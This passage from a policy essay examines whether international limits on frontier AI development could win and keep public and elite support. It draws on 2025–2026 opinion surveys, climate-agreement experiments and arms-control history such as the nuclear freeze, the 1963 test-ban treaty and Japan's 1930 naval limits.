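Limits also have opponents who dislike the AI companies. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that coordinated limits would protect established firms, which can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can, and warns that an international regime could import foreign restrictions on speech. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to an industry policing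 itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy, while others thought its proposal didn't go nearly far enough.

These critics want very different policies, but they all suspect that the people proposing the rules would benefit from them. Expert warnings won't remove that suspicion. Negotiators could answer it better if the leading companies visibly lost something under the rules, and if someone other than those companies decided when to relax them.

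### What surveys have asked

The main surveys from 2025 and early 2026 covered different topics. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll for its statement, and Pew compared general attitudes to AI. Two academic studies went into more detail. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) covers what people want from regulation, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers military uses.

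| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Spring 2025 | About 28,000 in 25 countries | Are they more concerned or more excited about AI? |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | About 2,000 in the United States | Should anyone develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable? |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025 | 14,239 in seven countries | Which of two proposals for regulating AI do they prefer? |
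| Jungherr and colleagues | January 2026 | 9,000 in nine countries | Do they support six military uses of AI? |

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent include people with no opinion and people who would be content with light regulation.

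Roussel and colleagues say that a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64 per cent figure, but that poll was on a different question. In it, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which someone can believe without wanting a prohibition. They also cite a poll from the same year in which about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause. That is more relevant, though six months is much shorter than the limits that MIRI or the AI Futures Project want.

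Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent of the time, a 12-point gap. The advantage of international over national rules was only about a quarter as large.

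| Country | Safety over innovation | Who should make the rules | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | Strong preference | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker preference | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
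| India | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |

The two countries that matter most for a limit are the only ones in the study whose citizens don't prefer international rules. This shouldn't worry negotiators too much, because people on average rated even the less popular options above the midpoint, so many of them would accept either. But an American president could not count on enthusiasm for international governance in general, and would need to explain why this particular danger requires a treaty.

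Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI "requires regulation". They may mean it, but agreeing is also safe, since the Chinese government regulates AI and says so proudly. Criticising official policy in China can be risky, so this answer is weak evidence of how people would react if the government gave up the AI race. All four surveys left out Russia, where wartime laws against criticising the armed forces make polling on security even harder to interpret. Finke acknowledges that public support for limiting AI looks plausible in the United States and Britain, but that there is little data on most countries.

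### Do people who expect growth want fewer limits?

Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest preference for safety in China and India, and suggest that people there may want growth driven by technology. This fits the idea that a country with more to gain from AI gives up more by accepting a limit. South Africa fits less well, because its economy has grown slowly for years, yet its citizens put less priority on safety than Americans do. Seven countries are also too few to separate the effect of expected growth from differences in government, wealth or trust.

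Comparing individuals gives somewhat better evidence. People who saw AI as an opportunity rather than a risk had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, as did people who expected it to harm them less. But the survey didn't ask how much economic growth people expected. Someone might see AI as an opportunity because it helps with homework, without having a view on whether it will double national income.

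People can want both innovation and rules. China had one of the highest levels of support for regulation but the weakest preference for safety. People in India and China might therefore more readily accept a limit that left useful applications alone than one framed around AI's dangers. India's government may also have more freedom to decide than America's. Pew found in 2025 that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans.

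### Approving of a limit and paying for it

None of these surveys mentioned what a limit would cost respondents. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) didn't either, although one of its questions, on support for "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans, was unusually close to an actual proposal. Someone can support such a ban without thinking about their pension fund, which may hold a lot of technology shares, or about the construction jobs a local data centre would have brought.

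The lead in the Future of Life Institute's poll could disappear quickly. If a third of the 64 per cent changed their minds once they learned what a pact would cost them, support would fall to about 43 per cent. In France in 2018, for example, large majorities wanted action on climate change, but a planned rise in fuel taxes set off the Yellow Vest protests, and the government abandoned the increase within weeks.

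For *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements. The agreements varied in what they would cost households, how countries would share the costs, how many countries would join, who would monitor them and what sanctions violators would face. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, shared the costs according to familiar ideas of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. People in all four countries responded similarly, even though some publics were much keener on climate policy than others.

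If opinion on AI works the same way, a pact between only the United States and China gives up some public support. Adding a few countries might be worthwhile for its effect on voters, even if those countries have no frontier AI to limit. Visible penalties for cheating could also help, because few people want to make a sacrifice that others avoid. But people who pay for emissions cuts usually see higher prices, whereas much of what they would lose under an AI limit is products that nobody has used yet, which they may not miss. They would notice falling share prices, though, and companies would have good reason to tell them that the limit was delaying cures.

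Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it left out household costs, the number of members and inspection. It shows that people like the aims of a safety agreement, but not how many would still choose one that made them poorer.

How advocates describe the choice may also affect public support. After reading Plan A, a writer at Semafor wondered whether a more optimistic message about prosperity would win it more support than fear. Kokotajlo replied that his group aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring. This is honest, but it leaves much of the political work to others, and no one has yet offered to do it.

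### Leaders and citizens

Experts who design a treaty may also overestimate how much other people trust the institutions that would run it. *The Elite-Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen, 2022) compared how citizens and leaders in politics, business, the media and other fields viewed six international organisations, including the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. It covered Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Leaders generally had more confidence in these organisations than citizens did, partly because they were better off, had different political values and trusted their own country's institutions more. Taxpayers might therefore be less reassured by a UN inspectorate for data centres than the experts who proposed it.

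On AI, however, Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other citizens did, and were no more in favour of international rules. If the same is true of policymakers, an agreement that puts safety first could be more popular with the public than with the elite, and ordinary voters might not be the first to abandon it. But most managers and professionals have no part in making AI policy, and the officials and researchers who want a limit may be quite different from them.

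### When the public wants to race

Public pressure can work against restraint. In 1909 the British government planned to build four new battleships, with four more if Germany's building programme required them. Newspapers and crowds demanded all eight at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government built eight. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in missiles, though the United States turned out to be ahead.

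Fear of AI could have a similar effect. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use, but found that they were more supportive. One explanation is that these respondents thought their country needed such weapons because others would have them. The survey can't establish this, and it covered armies using AI rather than companies developing it. But a campaign that convinces people that superintelligence would be very powerful might also convince some of them that their own country should have it first. To produce support for a limit, the campaign also has to persuade them that whoever built superintelligence first would lose control of it.

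People in all nine countries, including the United States and China, were less supportive of fully autonomous lethal force than of the other military uses of AI. An understanding that keeps humans in charge of weapons, like the one Bessent described in Shenzhen, is therefore more likely to win public support in both countries than opposition to military AI in general.

### What the nuclear freeze movement achieved

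The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is the best test of mass support for stopping an arms race. The arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. Polls typically found about 70 per cent of Americans in favour, and voters approved the freeze in all but one of the states that held referendums that year. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

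The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a nuclear freeze. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution in October 1983, and a year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won re-election, carrying 49 of the 50 states. Many people who wanted a freeze evidently voted for him because they cared more about other issues. Support for a freeze also dropped steeply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might be ahead or might be able to cheat. Support for an AI limit could drop in the same way when people are asked about China.

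The movement probably had some influence on what followed. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war and emphasised arms control more, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. Historians disagree about how much credit belongs to the protesters, to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons or to Gorbachev, who came to power after the movement had peaked. On the most favourable reading, mass pressure made a president more willing to negotiate and made his treaty easier to ratify, but the process took five years and required a new Soviet leader. Superintelligence might arrive before an AI campaign of that length could succeed.

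### Quiet agreements that lasted

Some small groups have made arms agreements that endured. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded within days with similar cuts. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or a legislative vote, although American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its cuts. The 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea also took effect without a Senate vote, and navies still use it.

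These agreements lasted without much support because few people opposed them. By 1991 the American army had little use for nuclear artillery shells in Europe, and naval captains gain nothing from accidental collisions. An AI incident channel or shared safety tests could last for the same reason. A limit on compute would face powerful opponents, so it would also need committed supporters.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a more useful precedent. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks, after years of earlier talks. By then, parents had been worrying for years about radioactive fallout in milk. Kennedy campaigned for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests remained legal, which made the treaty acceptable to the armed forces. A small group could move quickly because the public was already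 worried about a danger it could picture. The Hugging Face attack gave AI negotiators a similar danger to point to, but the attack didn't hurt anybody, and most voters have probably never used the company's website.

### Support without elections

Xi Jinping doesn't have to win over a hostile legislature or face an election, so in theory his win-set, the range of agreements he could get approved at home, is very large. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies treaties and doesn't defy the party's leadership. Xi could also keep a limit in place for as long as he ruled, though at 73 he would be unlikely to outlast a limit of several decades.

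China's leader would still need other people's cooperation to carry out a pact limiting AI. The army wants AI that can make decisions faster than its opponents, the security services want better surveillance, and local governments compete to attract AI companies. None of them can openly campaign against the leadership, but they could ignore an order, hide a project or argue for delay in private. Chinese negotiators would need a deal that these institutions could accept, and foreigners would find it very hard to judge whether they had one.

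A government that overrules its armed forces to accept arms limits can provoke violence at home, as Japan's did in 1930. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted new naval limits at a conference in London despite strong objections from the naval staff, and secured ratification that October. A month later an ultranationalist shot him, and he died of his wounds the next year. Japan had elections and a parliament, but the treaty's most dangerous opponents were officers and nationalists who thought the politicians had no right to make that decision.

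In Russia, formal ratification is an even weaker sign of lasting support. The Russian parliament ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000. In October 2023, after Vladimir Putin suggested withdrawing that ratification, the lower house approved the withdrawal with no votes against. Other governments would learn more from knowing whether the Russian armed forces and security services had their own reason to want a limit on AI, such as fear of falling permanently behind the United States and China.

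The difficulty of ratifying a treaty in Washington can be useful to the other side. If 67 senators vote for an AI limit, at least some members of both parties have probably defended it in public, which gives Beijing some evidence that the limit could survive the next election. Washington would get no comparable evidence from a unanimous vote in Beijing. It would have to rely on inspections and on whether China had started doing things its army would dislike, such as opening data centres to foreigners.
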